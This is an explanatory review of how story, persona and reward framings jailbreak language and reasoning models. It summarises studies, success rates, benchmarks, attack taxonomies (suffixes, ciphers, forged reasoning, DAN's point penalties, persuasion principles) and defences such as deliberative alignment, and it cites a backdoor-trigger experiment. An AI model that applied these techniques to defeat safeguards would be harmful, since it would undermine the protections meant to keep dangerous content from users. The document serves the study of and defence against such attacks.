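# Story, Persona and Reward Framing as Jailbreaks of Reasoning Models

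## Refusals, jailbreaks and reasoning models: the background

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots on these programs and train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

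Reframing attacks are readable, unlike jailbreaks that look like gibberish, and they change the setting of a request while leaving the request itself nearly intact. A user may put the request inside a piece of fiction (a story frame), give the model a character with looser rules (a persona frame), or promise points for answering and threaten penalties for refusing (a reward frame). Researchers use the unframed request, called the direct request, as the baseline.

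Since 2024, many leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might expose a forbidden request hidden in a story, or it might continue the story. Researchers disagree about which happens more often, partly because they use "reasoning" and "jailbreak" to mean different things.

### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the internet and some of it harmful. It learns to refuse in a later stage, safety training. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example replies to prompts, including refusals of some harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

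Developers usually add a second stage of training, in which people or other models rate replies and the model learns to produce replies like the better-rated ones. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

That identification can depend on tone alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, both asking for the same figures. The model answered the drier, more technical version in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Neither version had a story or a character.

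Part of the trouble may come from the refusals used as training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits these replies into the refusal itself ("I can't help with that") and the reason for it. The stock refusal phrases taught models to rely on superficial cues, so they refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones (over-refusal). Training on the reasons alone reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. The opposite error, answering a harmful request because it lacks the usual cues, seems just as likely, and the pyrotechnics question looks like an example.

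Standard safety training tends to be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so if a reply doesn't open with a refusal, the training does much less to prevent unsafe text in the rest. Other training methods can extend the effect further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule raised the average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens to 9.0 on the paper's scale, from 3.3 with a standard method.

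In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small models to refuse using three different methods, and found that the method, not only the data, changed how the models computed a refusal. Training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. Two models that refuse direct requests equally often may therefore compute their refusals differently, and there is no reason to expect both to resist the same attack.

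OpenAI has since moved away from the plain choice between answering and refusing. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues used a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and so gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer gets more reward the more it helps, and a refusal that offers good alternatives counts as helpful. The score depends on what the reply contains, whereas the older training depended on what the user seemed to intend. In principle, this should make disguised requests less of a problem, because the disguise doesn't change the dangerous content of the answer. In a controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

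### What the attacker can do

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the definition that most later work follows. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model's training forbids, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic answer to P by sending a modified prompt, P′. The attack fails if the model misunderstands P′ and writes about something else, even though the model hasn't refused.

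The attacker throughout is an ordinary user who can only type messages to the model under attack, the target model. The user cannot read or retrain the model's weights, change the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation), or edit the model's earlier replies. Wei and colleagues let the attacker read a reply and try again with different wording, while Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, allow only one prompt and one reply. Wei and colleagues' version is closer to what a determined user can do in practice.

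A commercial chatbot may also have system-level safeguards around the model, such as a classifier that screens user messages and the model's answers. Many experiments test the model without these safeguards, so their results describe the model's own refusals rather than the behavior of the whole product.

In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and ran nine of them on two recent small models. They concluded that a model that strongly refuses plain harmful prompts may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

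### Reasoning traces and where they come from

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a model that takes in a prompt and its context and outputs a trace T and an answer A. Several quite different procedures produce a trace, and the differences between them may matter more for safety than the trace itself.

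The oldest way to get a model to reason is prompted chain of thought. The user adds an instruction to work step by step, or includes a few solved examples with their working, and an ordinary chat model follows the pattern. The model isn't retrained, so it keeps whatever safety training it had, which may not have covered reasoning at all.

Other methods sample several paths. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times, with a new trace each time, and a program picks the most common final answer. In tree of thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps partway through its reasoning, and only the promising ones get extended. These methods also leave the model's weights unchanged. They were designed for problems such as arithmetic and puzzles, where it makes sense to pick the most common answer or the most promising steps. It is less clear what a majority vote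 means when some of the samples are refusals.

A reasoning model writes a trace without being prompted to, because its developers trained it to do so. Wang and colleagues see no obvious architectural difference between most reasoning models and earlier chat models. Developers often start from a finished chat model when they train a reasoning model.

One way to train such a model is imitation, also called distillation. Developers collect long reasoning traces, often from a stronger model, and fine-tune another model to reproduce them. The smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, were made this way. If the traces cover only mathematics and code, this training doesn't teach the model to reason about whether to answer a request.

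In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning traces, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI says in its o1 system card that it used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. For DeepSeek-R1, the reward came largely from simple automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. These checks are hard to game, but they don't measure whether an answer is harmful.

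The last mechanism, introduced in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), targets safety directly by teaching models the text of written safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers add the relevant rules to a prompt and have a reasoning model use them to write a trace and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the target model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows.

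OpenAI used this method for o3, the model that answered one version of the pyrotechnics question and refused the other. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 cites the weapons policy when it refuses, but starts directly on the engineering when it answers in full. Training on written rules helps when something in the request prompts the model to consult them.

A single model can also involve several of these mechanisms. OpenAI's models combine reinforcement learning with training on safety rules, and a distilled model imitates traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning. An experiment that compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model may therefore be comparing several mechanisms at once.

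### Measuring success

The standard measure is the attack success rate: the share of attacked requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Mazeika and colleagues write the formula for one forbidden behavior at a time; over a whole test set it becomes

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of attack prompts, xᵢ is one of them, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply, and yᵢ is the behavior the attacker wanted. The judge, c, returns 1 if the reply exhibits that behavior and 0 if it doesn't.

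Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 forbidden requests directly, and the judge marks 12 replies as harmful. The baseline is 12/200, or 6%. The researcher then puts each request inside a story, and the judge marks 70 replies as harmful, so the attack success rate is 70/200, or 35%. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute all 35 percentage points to the story frame, which accounts for only 29 of them.

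The measured rate depends on the judge c. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated direct requests scored 100% with a check for refusal phrases alone and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

The choice of requests also matters, and three test sets recur in this literature. One is AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. Jailbreak studies mostly use the instructions, which are repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports 520 instructions, 24 of which ask how to make a bomb. An attack that worked only on that topic would score nearly 5%.

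HarmBench has 510 behaviors. Of these, 200 are ordinary harmful requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 include a background passage that the request refers to, and 110 involve an image. A HarmBench score can therefore mean different things depending on which parts the researchers used, because reciting song lyrics and explaining how to make a nerve agent both count as failures, though they are very different ones.

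StrongREJECT is smaller, with 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that current models from the major providers refused and that had answers a person could check. The refusal requirement matters because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, some "harmful" test prompts aren't really harmful, and a model that answers them raises the success rate without having been jailbroken.

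### Reframing and the other attacks

A reframing attack changes the apparent setting, speaker or purpose of a request, but the request is still written in readable language. Four other kinds of attack appear very often in the same papers.

- A machine-found suffix is a string of apparent nonsense added to the request, which a program finds by searching for tokens that make a compliant opening more likely; Zou and colleagues ran the search on open models and found that the strings often worked on closed ones.
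- Encoded text hides the request in a cipher or a format such as Base64, which large models learn to read in pretraining but, as Wei and colleagues suggest, probably never learn to refuse in.
- Forged text imitates the model's own reasoning or an earlier reply, so that the decision to help appears to have been made already.
- Long padding surrounds the request with a great deal of harmless material, as in Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, an attack that weakens refusal by drawing the model through a long stretch of innocent reasoning.

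The distinction matters because much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from these other attacks. Wang and colleagues review jailbreaks of reasoning models including H-CoT, which supplies forged reasoning, and Mousetrap and SEAL, which make the model decode a disguised request. FicDetail, by contrast, is a reframing attack that builds up a fictional story over several messages. A single prompt can fit more than one category, as in a published example of H-CoT that also claims a teaching purpose.

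Results for one kind of jailbreak don't carry over easily to another. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models and found harmful answers to 35.7% of prompts in their role-play and template category, against 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, blunt commands to ignore the rules, and small changes of wording, and a baseline of 11.08%. Their automated judge made many errors, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is wide. They also suggest that the encoding attacks may have scored low because some models couldn't decode the message. If so, better reasoning could make these attacks more successful by helping models decode the request. That risk doesn't apply to a story in plain English, which needs no decoding.

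In "tree of attacks" (TAP), the tree describes how the attacker searches for a prompt, although the name resembles "tree of thoughts", a reasoning method. An attacking program writes several candidate prompts, discards the weak ones and writes variations on the rest. The target model may be an ordinary chatbot that does no reasoning. The name also doesn't indicate what kind of prompt the search will produce, which can be one with a story frame. *SoK* (2026), a catalog of prompt-injection attacks also known as PIAtlas, leaves search methods out of its classes of attack for a similar reason.

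## How a story, a persona or a promised reward changes what a model will answer

Most explanations of why reframing works start from two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023: the aim of being helpful competes with that of being safe, and safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

A chatbot learns to predict text, follow the user's instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals don't conflict on most prompts. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for prompts that force the model to choose between them, because the safe response, a refusal, would disobey a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

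Researchers tested GPT-4 with prompts that dictated the opening words of its reply. Such an instruction looks harmless, but a refusal is unlikely to follow a cheerful agreement. GPT-4 gave harmful information about crime and harassment when told to open this way, but not when told to open with a plain greeting. The effect therefore depended on what the opening made likely to come next, and adding an instruction was not enough to produce it.

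They call the other cause mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. Encoded text is the extreme case. Film scripts and theological disputes may be milder cases, since a model handles both fluently but has probably had little practice refusing requests framed that way.

Some evidence suggests that the training data did have this gap. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) collected 16,854 adversarial prompts from logs of ordinary people using chatbots and identified 105,438 tactics in them, about six per prompt, including changes of genre, disclaimers and jokes. These tactics fell into 5,688 distinct groups. Prompts sampled from three public safety-training sets had about two tactics each. The leading labs keep their safety data private, so commercial models may have had better coverage than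 this suggests.

The two causes suggest different fixes. If developers left stories out of safety training, they can add them. WildTeaming tried something similar and found that training on plain harmful requests helped against disguised ones and vice versa, while training on both gave the most robust refusals. Competing objectives look harder to fix, because a developer who wants a model to write convincing fiction and follow unusual instructions will keep rewarding the behavior that a story frame exploits. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't remove this conflict, because it comes from what the training optimizes. They also argue that larger models may have a wider mismatch if their abilities grow faster than safety training covers them.

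It is often hard to tell which cause makes a given attack work, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but notes that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. Wei and colleagues' main evidence is that attacks built on the two principles beat existing ones, succeeding on over 96% of their test prompts against the GPT-4 and Claude of early 2023. This shows that the principles are useful to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since an attack can succeed for reasons its designer didn't have in mind.

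### The implicit reward gap

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant whose system prompt contains a discount code and an instruction to keep the code from customers. The assistant has been trained to follow such instructions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that when a customer asks for the code, the assistant can only decline or reveal it.

Outsiders rarely know what rewards a developer used in training. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, infer them by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which is the same model before that training. If a reply became more likely, the training in effect rewarded it. They define the implicit reward, up to a constant factor, as

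r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y is a reply, π is the probability that the trained model gives that reply, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The reward gap compares a harmless reply, y⁺, with a harmful one, y⁻:

Δ(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = log [ π(y⁺ | x) π_ref(y⁻ | x) / ( π(y⁻ | x) π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) ]

A large positive gap means training pushed the model strongly toward the harmless reply on this prompt. A gap of zero means training did not change the balance between the harmless and harmful replies, and a negative gap means it pushed the model toward the harmful one.

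The table gives invented numbers for the discount code, using natural logarithms. The two story rows show alternative ways a story frame might succeed.

| Prompt | Before training: declines / reveals | After training: declines / reveals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 20% / 80% | 95% / 5% | 4.3 |
| Story, with the sign reversed | 5% / 95% | 4% / 96% | −0.2 |
| Story, with the gap merely smaller | 5% / 95% | 20% / 80% | 1.6 |

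On the direct request, training did its job. In the first story row the gap is slightly negative, which could happen if the same training also rewarded the assistant for finishing scenes the way customers asked. The other story row is less obvious. Training still favored declining, so the gap is positive, yet the assistant reveals the code four times out of five. Rearranging the formula shows why:

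log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ] = log [ π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] + Δ(x)

The left side is the log odds that the trained model declines, which equal the log odds before training plus the gap. A frame can therefore succeed by shrinking the gap, or by making the harmful reply so likely under the model before training that a gap of ordinary size can't offset it. Mismatched generalization would produce roughly the first effect, and the second is one form of competing objectives. The match isn't exact, because a single round of training can reward both helpfulness and refusal, in which case the two compete within the gap itself.

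Xie and colleagues tested the measure on models with a backdoor, a trigger phrase planted during training that makes the model answer harmful requests. With no trigger, the gap was negative on about 20% of prompts. Other models' triggers raised that to about 40%, and a model's own trigger raised it to nearly 99%. In a separate test with added suffixes, the gap distinguished successful attacks from failed ones better than the probability of the harmful text alone did.

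They didn't test stories, personas or promised rewards. Calculating the gap also requires probabilities from the model before and after training, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots. So for the attacks below, the gap is only a way to think about what a frame might do. All the measurements are of the models' replies.

### Stories

A customer who wants the discount code might ask the shop's assistant for a short scene in which a clerk whispers the current code to a friend. The customer now appears to want a story detail rather than a secret, but if the scene contains the real code, the customer can use it at the checkout. An invented code would serve the scene just as well, so the assistant can write it safely, and refusing to write about clerks at all would be over-refusal. Many harmful requests don't allow this substitution, because the user asks for a scene that is technically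 accurate.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement of this kind, used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from MLCommons' AILuminate test set in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmentary text for close reading, a scholastic theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each rewrite also gave the target model a scholarly task, such as interpretation or translation, that would naturally produce the forbidden material.

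Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55%. The theological style succeeded most often, at 64.68%, and the memoir least often, at 36.83%. Narrative therefore doesn't seem to be essential, since a dispute about doctrine isn't a story in the ordinary sense and the memoir is closer to one. Unfamiliar language and the scholarly task may matter more, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every rewrite changed the vocabulary, genre and task together. The rewrites also hide the request more than most story frames do, so they partly test whether the model can identify what the user wants.

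Galisai and colleagues think the refusals failed to generalize beyond familiar wording, and the size of the jump supports this interpretation. The explicit wording of the original requests probably helped keep the baseline low. A panel of three language models judged the answers and could count one as unsafe for cooperatively offering advice, even without any technical detail, so some of the 55% may be fairly mild.

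Rewritten requests succeeded 16.73% of the time against Anthropic's models, around 42% against OpenAI's, and more than 65% against those of several other companies. Compared with direct requests, the success rate rose most for Moonshot AI's models, by 72.5 percentage points, and by 14 for Anthropic's. Every company's models did worse on the rewrites, but the large gap between companies suggests that vulnerability to unfamiliar style isn't a fixed property of language models.

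A smaller study, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026), isolates the effect of fiction more cleanly. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju treat a model's safeguards as four checkpoints. Two check the request, one for suspicious words and one for harmful intent, and two check the answer for the same things. They acknowledge that real models don't divide so neatly, since training affects every stage at once. They used this scheme to design 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and tested them with 81 harmful requests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

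They graded each reply from 0, a full refusal, to 3, a full and detailed answer, and averaged the grades into a weighted attack success rate:

weighted rate = (1/n) × Σ (levelᵢ / 3)

A reply that refuses but still gives a few useful details scores a third of a point. The weighted rates for some of the techniques were as follows.

| What the prompt changed | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
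|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Letters swapped for symbols | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| Purpose: fiction | 54% | 35% | 83% |
| Purpose: academic research | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| Purpose: police training | 65% | 46% | 68% |
| Purpose: preventing the crime | 69% | 60% | 80% |

Changing a request's apparent purpose helped the attacker a great deal, but disguising its letters didn't help at all, and Claude sometimes pointed out the disguise before refusing. Of the four purposes, fiction worked best against Gemini but worst against GPT-5 and Claude, which leaked more when the prompt claimed a protective or professional reason. For those two models, a story seems to be a fairly weak pretext.

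Most of this leakage was partial. The four purposes together drew full answers 7% of the time from GPT-5, 3% from Claude and 33% from Gemini, compared with 2%, 2% and 11% for direct requests. In one published example, Claude refused to write a fake news article about a candidate, but when the request concerned a character in a thriller, it gave a general outline of how disinformation campaigns work, including the technical terms. The judge graded that as giving away most of the requested information, though the outline is arguably less alarming than the article would have been.

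Weighted rates rose further, to between 51% and 87%, when prompts also changed the form or angle of the answer, for example by asking how an investigator would detect a crime. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on the answer are the weakest part of the defense. But those prompts also claimed an innocent purpose, so the extra leakage comes from a combination of techniques. The study gives stronger evidence that these models handled suspicious spelling well and false purposes badly. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge, which could bias a study that ranks Claude safest, although it agreed with manual grading on 91 of 100 sampled replies.

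### Personas

The customer could instead ask the assistant to play a retired clerk who has never kept a secret, and then ask the clerk for the code. The request is the same, but a good reply is now one that fits the clerk's character, and playing her faithfully means giving the code away. To keep the secret, the assistant has to play the part badly or find something else for the clerk to say.

The evidence suggests that models often reply without either refusing or giving the harmful content requested. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, began with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, stripped of names and background. A program then generated new personas from them over 40 rounds, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals. The researchers tested the resulting personas on AdvBench and on requests from the TrustLLM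 benchmark, recording how often a model refused and, separately, how often a judge found its reply harmful.

| Model and test set | Refusals: no persona / persona | Harmful replies: no persona / persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% / 3.4% | 22.5% / 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% / 2.2% | 25.7% / 33.5% |

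Refusals almost vanished, but on AdvBench harmful replies barely increased, because the models wrote evasive or harmless replies instead. Counting refusal phrases would therefore have made the jailbreak look almost completely successful.

Removing the opening refusal released far less harmful text than it should have if that refusal were the only thing holding the text back, which complicates the idea that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. One possible explanation is that the program selected personas for low refusal rates, which an agreeable, evasive persona can achieve as well as a dangerous one. When the researchers selected for harmful replies instead, the best persona raised the rate of harmful replies on the TrustLLM set from 22.5% to 45.1%, while the model still refused 23.7% of the time.

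The personas were more effective when Zhang and colleagues added them to an existing attack that rewrites requests persuasively. On AdvBench, this raised harmful replies from 48.1% to 68.1% on GPT-4o-mini and from 54.6% to 71.2% on GPT-4o. The gains on the TrustLLM set were about 10 percentage points. The persona seems to make the model less likely to refuse outright, while the rewriting gives it a reason to answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) rests on a similar hypothesis, that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination because the resulting prompt falls outside what safety training covered. The average adversarial prompt in the chat logs used about six tactics, so tests of a single frame probably understate what determined users do.

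Zhang and colleagues summarize their result as a 50 to 70% drop in refusals, a smaller drop than the table shows. That range matches their results when they bred a persona on one model and used it on another. The effect varied by target model, with a persona bred on GPT-4o-mini cutting the AdvBench refusal rate to 1.5% on GPT-4o but only to 87.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

These numbers may not apply to an ordinary user, because the researchers put the personas in the system prompt, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't edit. They compared positions on GPT-4o-mini using the original 35 personas. The most effective persona lowered refusals on AdvBench to 47.5% when placed in the system prompt, 62.7% at the start of the user's message and 84.8% at the end. On GPT-4o, none of the 35 lowered AdvBench refusals below 93% in any position, and it took the automated search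 to find a persona that worked.

The models in this experiment are older and don't write a reasoning trace. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with attacks spread over several messages. Role-play was one of their strategies. Within each strategy, the success rates of the most and least vulnerable models were roughly 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the model attacked is a much better predictor of the outcome than the use of a persona.

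### Rewards

Promised rewards have the least evidence of the three frames. None of the experiments below compared a model's responses to the same forbidden request with and without a promise of points or payment for answering it.

In the shop, the customer would offer a five-star review for the code and threaten to take away points for every refusal. The offer and the threat are only text in the prompt. The assistant has no use for a review and no points to lose, and unlike a reward in reinforcement learning, a user's message doesn't update the model's weights. The text could still affect the answer, because offers and threats in human writing often come shortly before somebody gives in, and a model trained on that writing may continue the pattern.

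The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of prompts in which Reddit users asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. Version 5.0 added a penalty scheme, according to Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023), which drew on a CNBC report. The character started with 35 points, called tokens, lost four for each refusal, and died if it ran out. Vice reported the creator's claim that the prompt could produce violent stories and endorsements of discrimination.

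These anecdotes about an early chatbot don't show that the points did anything. DAN combined a persona, a long set of instructions and a threat, and the press reports include no test of one without the others. Wei and colleagues explain DAN without mentioning the points, so the penalty may have had no effect. In their account, the detailed instructions for playing the character engage the model's training to follow instructions, and a required label at the start of each reply makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* does list a broadly similar threat, assigning blame for non-compliance, among the tactics in real chat logs.

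The nearest controlled evidence is about persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Overall, the models complied in 35.3% of conversations with control prompts and 51.3% of those with persuasion prompts.

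| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble over a favor | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
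| Social proof | Others commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Praise and favors come closest to a reward, and they had the smallest effects, at seven percentage points each. Neither is quite a promise, because the praise was for past work and the user had already done the favor. In the published example for reciprocity, the user provides notes in both the control and persuasive versions, but only in the persuasive version did the user copy them out by hand. The seven points for reciprocity therefore measure the effect of the extra effort, and the favor itself may have had a larger effect or none.

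Compliance with the seven controls ranged from 19% to 57%, even though all used the same models and substances. That is a wider spread than any of the persuasion principles produced. The published control for commitment is the bare question, which got 47% compliance. If the published examples are typical, four of the seven persuasive prompts, including those using praise and favors, did worse than asking directly. It isn't clear why, though an elaborate set-up may look suspicious. An added appeal can therefore raise compliance compared with a matched control even when the whole prompt is a poor jailbreak.

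Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human text, where people defer to experts and return favors, and that training on human ratings then reinforces agreeable behavior, but they say they don't know. Some reasoning traces included remarks that the user was trying flattery. The group's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, with compliance rising from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. The pilot used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request, to insult the user, and any of these differences could help explain why its effect was larger.

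One experiment varied what the prompt rewarded, but it used arithmetic problems. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, problems in modular arithmetic, base conversion and dates. One version of the prompt praised caution, and the other praised confident, concise answers. They ran each version 24 times at medium reasoning and 24 times at high.

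At the medium setting, accuracy was 62.5% with praise for either caution or confidence. At the high setting, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence, a difference of three runs out of 24 that could easily be chance. The style of the answers shifted more. With praise for caution, the model hedged in three or four runs out of 24, compared with one with praise for confidence, and its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer. With praise for confidence, it gave eight wrong answers without hedging, compared with four with praise for caution.

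Ahmed and colleagues conclude that incentive wording changes a model's style more than its ability, and the result fits that reading, although the counts are tiny. The experiment had no version without praise, so it can't show which kind of praise moved the model away from its usual behavior. The model also had no reason to refuse the problems, so the experiment did not test how a promised reward affects willingness to answer, which may respond quite differently from skill at arithmetic.

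## The view that reasoning protects a model

If a customer asks the shop's assistant to write a scene in which a clerk whispers the discount code, the scene would still give the customer the code. An assistant that answers immediately has to recognize this from the wording of the prompt. One that reasons first can work out what the customer would learn from the scene and compare that with its instruction to keep the code secret. The same check works for the talkative retired clerk persona and the offer of a five-star review, because neither changes what the customer would learn.

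If this is right, reasoning addresses both causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. When safety training never covered theological disputes, a model can restate a request framed as one in plain terms, which the training did cover. When a prompt makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, the reasoning trace comes between the prompt and the answer, and a refusal follows naturally once the model has concluded in the trace that the request breaks a rule.

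Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), the OpenAI researchers who introduced deliberative alignment, blame many jailbreaks on two features of ordinary safety training. The model has to respond immediately, however complicated the request, and it has to infer the rules from large numbers of labeled examples instead of reading them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues that a model able to pass college mathematics tests can easily understand a list of rules, so the hard part is getting it to follow them. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a model could catch most of the jailbreaks then in circulation just by reasoning about whether the prompt seemed like one.

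Wang and colleagues concluded from work up to June 2025 that reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as earlier models, which counts against the hope that better reasoning makes models safer by itself. The view that reasoning protects a model is more plausible for models whose traces identify the harm. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave five open reasoning models the 313 StrongREJECT requests and looked for traces with at least one sentence that recognized the harm and used it as a reason to refuse, stop or change course. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote such a sentence in 99% of its traces and gave no unsafe answers. A small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did so in 49.8% of its traces, and only 53% of its answers were safe. The other three models fell in between, in the same order on both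 measures. Better safety training could have improved both numbers, so the pattern doesn't show that recognizing the harm caused the refusals.

### Deliberative alignment

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without safety data. Each training prompt has a safety category label, which determines the detailed rules the model sees while it writes example traces discussing those rules. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the traces.

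Keeping the rules in every prompt would be simpler, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that a full set of policies makes each prompt long and slow to process, and that the model may still miss the relevant instruction.

Reinforcement learning comes next, with rewards from a model that has access to the safety policies. Guan and colleagues say that fine-tuning supervises the process and reinforcement learning supervises the outcome. When they tested the stages separately, fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined it. No person writes or labels the answers. Earlier methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI also use written principles, but only to decide which answers to reward, so the model in training never learns the text of the principles.

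OpenAI illustrated the method with an example in which a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The user also instructs the model not to print the decoded message. The reasoning trace from o1 contains the decoded question, a statement that the user is trying to trick the model, and a review of the policy on illicit behavior, after which o1 refuses. The example shows the intended sequence clearly, but it disguises the request with a cipher rather than a story, persona or reward.

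The first results came from comparing o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that does not write a reasoning trace. The figures below are from OpenAI's o1 system card of December 2024.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless questions that sound harmful: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
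| Harmless requests with an image: answered | 48% | 96% |
| Mathematics tutor whose system message forbids giving the solution: solution withheld | 33% | 95% |
| Secret password, with the user trying to extract it: password withheld | 85% | 100% |

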